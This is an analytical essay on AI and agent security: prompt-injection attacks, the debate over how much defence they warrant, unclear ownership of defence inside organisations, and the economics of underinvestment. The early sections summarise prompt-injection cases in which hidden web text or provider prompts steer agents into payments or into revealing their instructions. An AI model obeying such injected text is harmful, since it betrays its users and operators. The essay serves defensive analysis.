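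Later reports describe more attempts to profit. In July 2026 the security vendor Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). By August, criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection (Underhill, 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*). Check Point, which also sells security products, detected about five times as many of the longer malicious injections in May as in March. Stojan reports that they were approaching 1% of the prompts the company observed. These figures count detections rather than losses, and Google's experience with false positives is a reason to treat automated counts with caution. But a fivefold rise in two months is large enough that there would still be an increase even if the counts were off by a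 good deal.

Respectable companies have also used the method. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions. The prompts were part of its measures against abuse, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). An operator that guards only against criminals may overlook a cloud provider or website that wants to know more about its visitors.

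Researchers keep breaking AI agents. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four teams did so in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome (Anthropic's browser agent) and the memory that an agent keeps between tasks. *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that in a review of 100 agents in commercial use, only 11% withstood a single hostile document. That figure deserves caution because it depends heavily on the instructions in the document and on what counts as failure.

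There are many successful demonstrations of attacks on agents and a growing number of real attempts, but few documented losses. Losses may soon follow, as they did when criminals learned to exploit earlier kinds of software, or the attacks may be harder to turn into money than they look. Google expects the attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can use their own agents to reduce their costs.

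### Are the attacks too hard to be worth much defence?

Gupta and Dasgupta judged in 2021 that standard cybersecurity practice was nearly enough, because evasion is difficult in practice. They cited detection rates of around 99% for some common attacks. Subtle changes to a physical object tend to fail, and larger ones are easier to detect. Repeated probing takes time and computing power, particularly against a system that its owner updates often.

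These obstacles still protect a camera at a factory gate, but they do little for an agent that reads email. An instruction in an email reaches the model exactly as the attacker wrote it, whatever the lighting. The attacker also doesn't need to break in first, because the bank's assistant is set up to read messages from strangers. In the 2021 picture, an intruder with access to the system had no need to fool the model, whereas fooling an agent's model can be how an attacker gets access.

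Gupta and Dasgupta's advice about standard practice has lasted better than their estimate of the threat, because access control and intrusion detection also help to contain a hijacked agent. These measures now take more work, since someone must apply them to every tool the agent can use. Gupta and Dasgupta did warn that leaving the growing threat unaddressed would be "disastrous", given how much depended on AI.

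### Do real attackers use simpler means?

Academic attacks often rely on a model's gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter its answer. Apruzzese and colleagues argued that real attackers use simple tactics instead, and that security practitioners therefore have not prioritised defences against the academic attacks. The phishing pages with cropped and blurred images, mentioned earlier, came from their study. Most of the other pages that the detector could not classify with confidence were unlike anything in its training data.

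Part of the explanation is that attackers rarely face a model on its own. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block attacks that rely on volume, such as repeated queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. Because the decision depends on several layers and is delayed, a spammer learns little from any one attempt.

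Researchers usually measure the cost of an attack by the number of queries it sends to the model, but a real attacker also has to pay for skilled labour. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. An attacker in a hurry might well prefer the method with more queries. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude from this that attackers will choose the cheapest route to their goal and that defenders should prioritise the most likely threats. But on their title's claim that real attackers don't compute gradients, they write in their slides that "we cannot prove it (yet)".

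The argument holds up well in 2026 for some systems, such as network intrusion detectors, which watch traffic for signs of a break-in. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot normally see such a detector's gradients or send it test queries, and that the rules network traffic must obey limit how far anyone can alter it. Simple changes made blindly are more practical for an attacker, so an expensive defence against gradient attacks would bring the detector's owner little benefit.

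But an attacker without gradients may still be strong. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the ones that work best and repeats. This search works much like a gradient attack and differs mainly in how it picks the changes to try. A company that dismissed gradient attacks because real attackers don't compute gradients could still be vulnerable to this one.

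In 2022, the simplicity of real attacks was a reason not to worry much about the elaborate ones in research papers. With agents, that simplicity is a reason for concern, because prompt injection, which researchers do study, is about as simple as an attack can be. The attacker writes instructions in ordinary language, and if attackers choose the easiest method, many will choose this one. Google's findings fit what Apruzzese and colleagues would have predicted, since most of the injections on the web were crude. The need for skilled labour is also becoming less of an obstacle now that programs such as Shade can refine attacks automatically.

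Hiding a system from attackers, as Facebook does with its layers, can still help a bank with a private assistant, but it can't help users of a popular agent that anyone can obtain.

### Is good design enough?

Raff and colleagues make the most detailed case against heavy spending on robust models, meaning models that attackers cannot easily fool. They estimated that training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model. A robust model also usually makes more mistakes in everyday use, which its owner must accept even if no attack ever comes.

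They set out the trade-off in a simple model. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. The calculation assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles any other input. If an error costs the same whether or not an attacker caused it, the two models break even when

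z = A × p

If accuracy is 95% and attacks make up 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points. The robust model must therefore be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, before counting the extra cost of training it. If attacks are rarer, the acceptable loss of accuracy is smaller.

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of error may differ in cost by orders of magnitude. If a bank lends to the wrong person by mistake, it can usually pursue the borrower, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. If an attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, their equation gives

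z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

Suppose an ordinary mistake by the bank's email assistant, such as quoting the wrong fee, costs $20 to put right, and a leak of many customers' records costs $2 million. Then r is 100,000, and stopping attacks would justify giving up about 0.94 percentage points of accuracy even if only one message in ten million were an attack. If the bank limits the assistant to one customer's record at a time, so that a leak costs perhaps $200, r falls to 10. Attacks would then have to make up about one message in a thousand to justify the same loss of accuracy. These dollar figures are only illustrative, but they show why the bank should limit the assistant's access before it adopts a more robust model.

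Raff and colleagues broadly recommended this too. They thought evasion by an attacker with limited knowledge was realistic. They considered the theft of training data solvable by other means, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can pick out one person's record. They rated poisoning unrealistic for most companies. They proposed protecting systems through design changes outside the model. A company can require customers to register before using a system, retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and sign each item of training data cryptographically to reveal later tampering. It can also have experts check a random sample of the model's decisions to estimate p. In the Chinese tax fraud, they thought fingerprints would have been a better check than faces, and registering people in person and issuing each of them a cryptographic key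 better still.

The preference for design over robustness has persisted since agents arrived and has gained support, as the NCSC now gives similar advice about prompt injection. It also suits customers of hosted models, who cannot train a robust version themselves.

Their estimates of likelihood fit current systems less well. They rated poisoning unrealistic partly because tampering with enough training data takes a lot of effort. An attacker can now achieve a similarly lasting effect without changing that data. Check Point describes a planted configuration file that an agent loads and trusts in every session, so one successful attack keeps working. Registration is also poorly suited to an assistant meant to read mail from anybody.

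Designing agents safely also requires continuing work. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that one solves before moving on, because agents act more and more independently on a widening range of content. If a company treats safe design as a one-off task at launch, its protection will be out of date after it adds a few connectors. Raff and colleagues predicted that as companies improve their ordinary security, attacks on the model will eventually become the easiest way in, and they wrote that robustness should be part of every company's long-term plans.

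They also made exceptions for organisations that should act sooner. These were governments, banks and other institutions that offer attackers a high reward, and successful suppliers of models that other companies build on. In 2023 this was a fairly small group. It has grown as companies have started using agents, because thieves can profit from attacking an agent that reads a company's mail and pays its invoices, even at a plumbing firm.

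Raff and colleagues' first recommendation for these organisations was to list the models they use and work out which attacks are plausible against each. This takes little effort compared with robust training, and sceptics about the threat have little reason to object. Yet roughly a third of organisations in the World Economic Forum's survey had no process for checking the security of AI tools before deployment. Some may use AI only for tasks where an attacker has nothing to gain, but any that have given an agent access to money or private records are doing less than even the sceptics advise.

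## Why defence goes unassigned inside organisations

Even listing the plausible attacks on each model has to be somebody's job. Defence needs people who understand the model and people who understand attackers, and in most companies they work in different teams. Many people who build models assume that security staff protect those models, but the security staff may never have looked at one.

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed account of how this happens. They recruited 21 data scientists and data engineers through Upwork, a platform for freelancers, and paid them $89 each to be interviewed. The participants lived on five continents and had at least a year's experience of building predictive models, or gathering data for them, in a company. The job advertisement did not mention security, to avoid attracting mainly people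 who cared about it. The interviewers asked about current projects first, to see whether anyone would bring up security unprompted.

Nearly half of the participants in a study by Mink and colleagues did not know about adversarial attacks, and only one had ever implemented a defence. The study found three barriers. First, employers gave practitioners no reason to learn about attacks, and good teaching material was scarce. Second, practitioners had no way to assess the risk to their own models. Third, their companies' structure and goals favoured other work.

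### From requirements to monitoring

Participants mostly learned what a project, a compliance course or a degree required of them. Only one, a defence contractor, recalled an assigned task that explicitly included attacks on models. Clients and managers often set the requirements, and participants doubted that these people knew about such attacks. Even the contractor's clients often did not ask for protection, so the team had to insist on it. Compliance courses covered passwords and phishing. Three participants had encountered attacks on models at university, and each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms.

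One team often prepares the data and another trains the model, which makes poisoning harder to prevent. Some data scientists did not know how their data had reached them or whether anyone had checked it, and several participants considered data safe simply because it was internal. One data engineer knew little about the models that colleagues would build from the data. An engineer in that position can hardly tell which records an attacker would want to change.

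Participants tested their models, sometimes thoroughly, but for ordinary errors. One promised colleagues a treat if they could break the model. Others tried negative numbers, very large numbers or complicated sentences. Such tests find mistakes that an honest user might trigger, but an attacker may search systematically for an input that produces one particular wrong answer. Only one participant had deliberately tested a model against attacks before release.

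Some also misjudged what an attacker would need. One believed that evading their company's models would require breaking into its servers, although customers could query the models over the internet and sending queries can be enough. Another, a manager in banking, relied on the security team as the first line of defence but had never worked on a project with it. Conventional security keeps intruders out, but it does not stop a client with a valid account from using queries to extract training data.

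Before release, defence competes with deadlines, budgets and accuracy. One participant said that projects left neither time nor energy for it. The defence contractor thought a company would need three or four specialists, costing millions of dollars a year. Another participant said that a bank could not accept a loss of accuracy, so the security staff would have to adapt. That may be the right decision, since the break-even calculation by Raff and colleagues often favours the ordinary model. But their calculation requires an estimate of how often attacks occur, and a company that never looks for attacks has no basis for one.

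None of the 21 monitored their models for attacks after release. Some tracked accuracy or compared the latest data with the previous month's, some waited for clients to report errors, and several did no monitoring at all. Comparing data might reveal heavy poisoning, but it would probably miss a single altered input. Grosse and colleagues found that organisations have more defences if they have experienced an attack or expect one. A company that cannot detect attacks has little reason to expect them, so it is less likely to defend its next project.

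### Who practitioners thought was responsible

When Mink and colleagues asked who was responsible for security, one participant said there was no such person, and another said that nobody at their companies cared about protecting models. Only one participant knew of a team dedicated to attacks on machine learning. Some participants acted on their own sense of duty. One had removed private information from a dataset without being asked. Others did only what their role required, and several of these said that the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company should deal with attacks, whether or not those people knew anything about machine learning. A web developer, for example, can limit how many queries a customer sends but probably cannot retrain the model.

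Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, found something similar in 15 interviews at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Four participants placed responsibility outside their own team. One called attacks on models a concern for other teams, and another thought the main weakness would be a break-in at the client. Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability. One participant in medicine could not see what anyone would gain by fooling the model. Participants did not dismiss conventional threats, such as stolen passwords, in this way. Their doubts may have been justified for some products, but one participant in cybersecurity had already seen criminals exploit gaps in AI systems to commit fraud.

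Several of these companies had defences without knowing it. They retrained models to improve accuracy, or had people review results to catch mistakes, and both measures can make an attack harder. A team that retrains only for accuracy may stop when accuracy levels off, and nobody will notice that the company has lost a protection.

*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 83 practitioners and asked who took care of model security at their workplace. Most named themselves, a group or a designated expert, but some, at companies of all sizes, answered "nobody".

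Even when someone is in charge of defence, that person may not know what to look for. Of the 83 respondents, 24% had never heard of any of the four attacks in the questionnaire. About two thirds considered model security important or very important, but those who rated it highly did not know more about attacks and defences. Awareness was probably lower among practitioners in general, because the survey was openly about security and privacy and participants were unpaid, which would have attracted people interested in the subject.

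### What samples of 21 and 12 can show

Interviews with 21 people can show that defence goes unassigned in some companies and explain how, but they cannot show how common this is. Even in a random sample of 21, finding that nobody monitored for attacks would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with as many as 13% of practitioners doing so. This sample was not random, and Mink and colleagues caution that people on Upwork may not represent all practitioners. Freelancers may know less than permanent staff about who handles security at a company.

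The study also included no security staff, who might have been monitoring some of the models without telling the data scientists. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Microsoft's 2020 interviews included both groups and still found little protection.

A smaller study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), suggests that training in security makes people take attacks more seriously. It surveyed 12 professionals, recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni network, and reports that concern about attacks correlated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning.

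The published counts do not support this contrast. The paper measures concern by asking how relevant security is to machine learning. One of the seven participants who had studied security answered "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five who had not. If anything, those without the training rated security as more relevant.

The statistics are also wrong. Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for small samples. It calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a table at least as unlikely as the one observed. If the 12 answers stay fixed, there are 792 ways to choose which seven people studied security. Of these, 28 produce the published table, which gives the paper's figure of 0.035 (28/792). But the test must also count the 29 choices that produce even less likely tables. The correct result is 57/792, or 0.07, which is above the usual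 threshold of 0.05. The same correction gives about 0.80 for experience in security, and about 0.07 for the table behind the paper's figure on machine-learning education. The two kinds of education therefore give almost the same result. With only 12 people, though, the study could easily have missed a real effect of either.

### Who owns the security of AI agents

IT and security professionals disagree about who is responsible for what AI agents do, even though protecting agents depends heavily on access control, which security teams already manage. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, asked 228 of these professionals who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, 28% said security or IT, 25% said development or engineering, 18% said business or product owners, and 15% were unsure.

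These figures don't fully support the article's headline, which says that at most companies nobody knows who owns agents' access. One company may hold its security team responsible and another its developers, and both may have a clear rule. The 15% who were unsure are better evidence of a missing owner. But even a clear rule about who answers for an incident may not help prevent one, since a company can hold its security team responsible for an agent whose permissions the developers chose. The survey also found that 43% of organisations let agents use shared or generic accounts and 31% let them act under a human user's identity. Most could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, which makes it harder to trace an incident to whoever should have prevented it.

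Another 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance measured ownership more directly. Only 15% of organisations said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner, and 54% had between one and 100 unapproved agents. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) reports that, of more than 300 security executives, fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what the agents could access or what they were allowed to do. Okta sells identity and access management software, so it benefits from such worries, but its result fits the others.

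Mink and colleagues' interviews hardly touched on the problem of unapproved agents. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of senior decision-makers in critical infrastructure, traces unofficial use of AI to a mismatch between what the work demands, the skills available and the rules the organisation enforces. If an employee connects an agent to a mailbox without telling anyone, no security team can review its permissions. Even developers of official agents often leave security to vague instructions in the model's prompt or to users who cannot fully judge the risk, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026).

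For agents, the main difficulty now seems to be that several teams each control part of the system, whereas earlier it was often that nobody had thought about the attack. In the January survey, 81% agreed that manipulated prompts could make an agent reveal credentials, and 32% reported checks on sensitive actions while an agent is running. Many of Mink and colleagues' participants had not known about attacks on models, and none had monitored for them. Some of this difference must come from the January survey asking security professionals instead of data scientists.

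The people who build models show less sign of change. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes security as still largely dependent on how much individual practitioners know. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that developers often lack clear, practical guidance on defences.

### Remedies within one organisation

Researchers and consultants propose several ways to make defence part of a project. The evidence that these methods work comes mainly from ordinary software, and Mink and colleagues did not test their own recommendations on machine-learning teams.

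The simplest remedy is to name an owner. Mink and colleagues recommend explicitly assigning responsibility for attacks on models. Research they cite on ordinary software suggests that people neglect security tasks over time in favour of other assigned work unless the security tasks are explicitly assigned too. Deloitte suggests that chief information security officers press for named ownership and clear decision rights, even for risks outside their own department. A bank could make one manager answerable for its email assistant and list who checks the training data, who tests the model and who sets the permissions. That manager would need a budget and the power to delay the launch, or they would be blamed for attacks they had no means to prevent.

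Threat modelling means working out, while a system is still being designed, who might attack it, what they would want and how they could get it. The bank's engineers could have used it to find and narrow the email assistant's excessive access before connecting it to the mailbox. Data scientists and security staff should do this together, since each group knows about weaknesses that the other may miss. The discussion also has to be specific. One practitioner whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed could say little more than that threats were everywhere.

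A company can make adversarial tests a condition of release. Mink and colleagues suggest a company policy requiring teams to evaluate models with existing security tools, though their participants knew of none of them. The company would need to decide beforehand what rate of successful attacks would block a launch and who could grant an exception, because a team close to a deadline will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets.

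Experiments with computer science students support writing defence into the requirements. Boenisch and colleagues report that the students used security measures significantly more only when someone explicitly asked them to, and that knowing about security did not guarantee that they wrote secure programs. This suggests that training alone will achieve little. Kakkad and colleagues tried a form of training in which 15 students attempted two puzzles about manipulating a model through its training data. Afterwards more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security, but the study measured opinions, so it cannot show whether the students would defend a model at work.

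The last proposal is to place security staff in model teams, or to encourage a "champion", a team member who takes a particular interest in security. In ordinary software development, champions have raised awareness, improved contact with security teams and led developers to adopt more protections. A survey of app developers linked involving security experts to more frequent security updates, though fewer than a quarter of the developers had access to an expert. Companies that involve experts may have been more careful to begin with, so the link does not prove that the experts caused the more frequent updates.

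An enthusiastic champion may not know how to defend a model, so Mink and colleagues also recommend a specialist role. For companies that cannot afford one, they suggest that someone on the security team learn more about machine learning. Either way, the rest of the team may leave everything to that person, as has happened in ordinary software.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* argues for reducing how much developers need to know. It proposes ready-made tools that a developer could add with a simple command, such as sandboxes, which limit what an agent can reach. This would suit many of Mink and colleagues' participants, who said they would look for defences in the software packages and cloud platforms they already used. Even with a sandbox, the bank would have to assign someone to decide which customer records an email assistant needs.

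## Why organisations spend less on defence than society would want

A bank can give every defence task to a capable employee and still spend too little, because much of the loss from an attack falls on other people. If its email assistant leaks account details, the bank has to investigate and apologise, but its customers may suffer the fraud that follows. Economists call a cost that one party's decision imposes on others an externality. The bank has little reason to count such costs when deciding how much to spend on defence.

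### Defenders who do not bear the loss

The economics of security grew partly out of a puzzle about cash machines. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, described it in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). When a customer in the United States disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security than European ones, yet suffered much less fraud.

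American banks were generally liable for card fraud, while British banks could usually avoid paying for it. British banks spent more on security than American banks but suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), attribute this to British bank staff, who knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and became lazy and careless. So a defender who does not bear the loss may spend badly as well as too little, and a large security budget does not prove that the incentives are right. Legal theorists would place liability on whoever can best manage the risk, and the American rule came closer to that.

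The economist Hal Varian noticed a related problem in 2000, when attackers were taking over home computers and using them to flood websites with traffic. As Anderson tells it, a user might pay $100 for software to protect their own computer, but not even $1 to stop it from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. A hijacked AI agent that sends malicious messages to everyone in an address book creates the same problem. The company that runs the agent pays for any limit on what it can send, while other companies get most of the benefit. The White House Council of Economic Advisers wrote in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that such externalities may make it rational for companies to underinvest.

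### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra. Let L be the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks at all. If the firm spends z, one of their formulas for the remaining probability of a breach is

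S(z,v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

where α and β measure how much protection the money buys. More spending always helps, but each further euro helps less than the one before. The firm's net benefit is the fall in its expected loss minus what it spends:

[v − S(z,v)]L − z

The firm should keep spending until one more euro would reduce its expected loss by only one euro. If β = 1, this happens when vαL / (αz + 1)² = 1, so the best amount to spend is

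z* = (√(vαL) − 1) / α

If vαL is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing.

Suppose a bank is certain that someone will attack its email assistant. The attack has a 50% chance of success and would cause a loss of €4 million, so v = 0.5 and L = €4 million. Let α be 0.00001 per euro, so the first €100,000 spent on defence halves the chance of a breach. Then vαL is 20, its square root is about 4.47, and the bank's optimal spending is about €347,000. This leaves an 11% chance of a breach and cuts the expected loss from €2 million to about €447,000.

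Now suppose that €3 million of the €4 million loss would fall on the bank's customers. The bank counts only its own €1 million, so vαL is 5. It spends about €124,000, which leaves a 22% chance of a breach. Raising its spending to €347,000 would cost another €224,000 and reduce its own expected loss by only €112,000, so a bank that considers only its own accounts won't spend the extra money. But doing so would also reduce its customers' expected loss by €335,000. If the bank bore a twentieth of the loss or less, it would spend nothing.

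The size of this gap depends on α, which nobody has measured for defences against prompt injection. Gordon and Loeb also warned that there is no simple way to determine the probabilities of an attack and of its success. The direction is much more certain because, under any formula of this kind, a firm that counts less of the loss will never choose to spend more.

### The 37% limit and its exceptions

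Gordon and Loeb proved that under this formula, and under a second one, a firm should never spend more than 1/e (about 37%) of vL, the loss it would expect without extra spending. If β = 1, the limit is 25%, and the €347,000 in the example is about 17% of €2 million.

The limit is based only on the firm's own expected loss. If a bank bears a quarter of the loss, its expected loss is €500,000 and its limit is 37% of that, or about €184,000. Even if it spent that much, it would fall well short of the €347,000 that would be best for the bank and its customers together.

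The limit can also fail when a firm is starting from nothing. Gordon and Loeb assumed that the firm already has some security in place, so that even a small extra sum brings some benefit. A company protecting its first AI agent may have to hire a specialist or build a sandbox before it gets any benefit. If those fixed costs came to €400,000 in the example, the total would be about €747,000, just over 37% of the expected loss of €2 million. That would still be well worth paying to avoid most of the loss.

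Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every formula that meets their conditions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) showed that it does not, using a formula that lets a firm remove the risk completely for a finite sum. If that sum roughly equals the expected loss, the firm should spend about half that amount, which removes about three quarters of the risk. Willemson then adjusted the formula to satisfy the original conditions exactly, and the result still held. When he relaxed a requirement on how smoothly the benefits of spending tail off, the best level of spending could come close to 100% of the expected loss.

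The model also assumes that the firm cares only about average losses, which is unrealistic if a single attack could ruin it. It covers only a single period, although real attacks may come in waves once a method becomes known. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to cover such waves.

Under Gordon and Loeb's second formula, protecting a very vulnerable system becomes so expensive that the firm may do best not to try. In their example, with a potential loss of $400,000, extra spending is worthwhile only if the chance of a successful attack is between about 10% and 70%. An AI agent that reads strangers' messages and has broad powers could well be above that range. It would then make sense for the bank to reduce the possible loss by restricting the agent's access, instead of trying to make the model harder to fool.

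In the original model, the firm takes that loss as given. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) lets the firm choose how widely to deploy AI as well as how much to spend on security. If a firm doubles both, the chance of a breach stays the same but the damage from one doubles, because the system reaches more of the business. Choi assumes that more capable systems also come with broader access, though companies can prevent this with better controls. When potential losses are high and controls are weak, it can then be rational to deploy a better model less widely than a worse one. If breaches also harm outsiders, society would want this in more cases. A firm that ignores such harm will therefore tend to deploy its agents too widely, which cannot be seen from its security budget.

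### Who leaves the work to whom

So far the bank's security has depended only on its own spending. When several organisations share a system, each can also free-ride, leaving the work to others while enjoying the result. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) analyses cases where security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the weakest party or on the best party. Anderson and Moore illustrate these three cases with a medieval city. In a war of attrition, all the citizens' efforts add up. In a siege where each family guards a stretch of wall, the city's survival depends on the laziest family. If champions settle the dispute in single combat, the outcome depends only on the strongest knight.

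The Gordon–Loeb formula can show who free-rides. Suppose a large bank and a small bank use the same assistant, and a successful attack would cost the large bank €4 million and the small one €1 million. v and α are as before, and each bank acts in its own interest.

| Security depends on | Large bank spends | Small bank spends | Chance of breach | Best for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | €347,000 | Nothing | 11% | €400,000 in total, leaving 10% |
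| Weakest party | €124,000 | €124,000 | 22% | €254,000 each, leaving 14% |
| Best party | €347,000 | Nothing | 11% | €400,000 by one bank, leaving 10% |

If the banks' efforts add together, the small bank free-rides. It would have paid for €124,000 of protection, but the large bank has already bought more than that. Finding flaws in a shared model works roughly the same way, because every operator or researcher who tests it may find something new. The customers with the most at stake do the testing, and smaller ones benefit without contributing.

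If security depends on the weakest party, nobody can free-ride in the usual sense, because no one else's effort makes up for what that party leaves undone. A large bank cuts its spending to match a small bank's, since anything more would be wasted, and it would gain by paying for some of the small bank's defences. Connectors in an AI supply chain are often like this. If any of an agent's 20 connectors can open the customer database, an attacker needs to compromise only the one with the most careless maker. The same is true of training data if one poisoned source is enough to plant a backdoor. Adding more parties makes such a system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless one.

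If security depends only on the party with the best defence, the small bank free-rides again, but sharing the work is now a mistake. Two banks that each spent half of the €347,000 on separate defences would leave an 18% chance of a breach. A developer's training against prompt injection works this way, since every operator that uses the model benefits.

Defence in layers is also close to the best-party case. Any one reliable barrier would have stopped the leak from the bank's email assistant, so each party has a reason to hope that another will build one. If two parties had equal stakes, each would do best to wait for the other, and both might wait too long. Real barriers are imperfect, so extra layers help, but a vendor and an operator can each use a layer the other controls as a reason not to add their own.

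A model developer can free-ride on its customers too. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a legal minimum might encourage this if it applies only to the firms that adapt a model. Suppose that, on some scale of safety, the developer would normally bring a model to 3 and the firm adapting it would add 5, for a total of 8. If the law requires the firm to bring the model to 7, the developer may do nothing, knowing that the firm must make up the difference. The final product is then less safe than it would have been without the law.

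### One model, thousands of operators

These problems are larger because many companies use the same few models. Suppose an attack on a popular model costs €50,000 to develop and brings in €500 from each operator. The attacker would lose money if only 50 operators used the model, but would take in €1 million if 2,000 did. If each of those 2,000 operators loses €1,000, they lose €2 million in total, so together they would benefit from paying the vendor €500,000 for a fix. But none of them would pay more than €1,000 alone, and each would rather the others paid.

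*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this situation most directly. One provider trains a model and sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Only the firms suffer when the model misbehaves, but the provider still has a reason to make it safer, because a safer model is worth more to the firms and the provider can charge them a higher fee. The formula for the risk of accidents is mathematically the same as Gordon and Loeb's, though Tsoy derives it from research on how models improve with more training data.

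The provider may invest too little because its fee captures only part of the value its work creates. Suppose the firms pay by subscription and also do some training of their own, and the provider has enough bargaining power to keep half the gains. Suppose also that its general safety data suits the firms' tasks imperfectly, so that 10,000 of its examples help a firm as much as 100 of the firm's own. The provider then collects only about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the whole industry's profits. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more, but none asks for it because each negotiates separately.

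Competition, by contrast, leads each firm to invest more than would be best for the industry's total profit, partly to take business from its rivals. This does not show that the firms invest enough for society, because Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. The analysis is also theoretical and covers ordinary accidents that more training makes rarer. It may not apply to an attacker who studies a model to find its remaining weaknesses.

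### Robustness that buyers cannot see

Even a buyer willing to pay for a secure product may have no way to recognise one. Anderson illustrates this with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. Half of the cars are good and worth $3,000, and the other half are "lemons" worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which are which, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so soon only lemons are left and the price falls to $1,000.

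Buyers of security software also struggle to tell how secure a product is, and Anderson and Moore add that often even the vendor does not know. Robustness to attack is particularly hard to see in AI. A bank can tell within a week whether an assistant writes good replies, but it learns how well the assistant resists attack only when a competent attacker tries. A vendor that has spent €2 million on resistance must charge more than one that has spent nothing, even though their demonstrations look equally impressive.

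Published test results help buyers, but a single figure may be of little use. In Anthropic's coding tests, Claude Opus 5 without extra safeguards resisted nearly all attempts by one automated attacker but few by a stronger one. A vendor could honestly advertise either result. A simpler label may be enough to steer buyers away from the worst products. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a user study that simulates a market of good and bad AI systems, describes how even a basic badge can reduce harmful adoption if low ratings reliably identify the bad systems. That study concerned accuracy, though. Unlike accuracy, security can drop suddenly when someone invents a new attack.

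It also matters who pays for the testing. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme, the government evaluated products that it was going to rely on itself. Under the later Common Criteria, vendors paid commercial laboratories and so had a reason to look for the most lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and found the results unsatisfactory in all of them. Disputed evaluations are probably worse than most, but the incentive applied to every product. It applies to AI developers too, since they choose many of the tests in their own system cards.

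A bank's customers know even less about its security than the bank does. The Bank of Canada's *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024) describes firms that protect both themselves and their clients, who cannot observe how much the firms spend on security. The firms try to signal their security to attract business, but still invest too little.

Competition to release products early further discourages spending on defence. Anderson argued in 2001 that "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" was a rational policy for software companies, because the first product to win a large market tends to keep it. Such a company must also attract developers to its platform, and strict security makes their work harder. AI vendors face a similar choice over how much access connectors give agents. An agent that can open everything from the start works at the first attempt, whereas narrow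 permissions cause errors and helpdesk calls. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI developers, whose high fixed costs and low costs per customer favour whoever grows fastest. It also notes that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. Tsoy's paper adds theory to this argument but no measurements. The effect may be weaker than in 2001 because the vendor of a hosted model can improve it for every customer at once, so shipping early does less lasting damage than it did with software on a disc. However, permissions that customers have already granted are harder to take back.

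### What pushes spending up

Large customers can demand security that smaller ones couldn't negotiate. If a big bank makes a vendor add narrower permissions to a connector, every other customer can use them too. Such demands are probably growing, since the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey found a sharp rise in security assessments of AI tools, but they are limited to protections that customers know to ask for.

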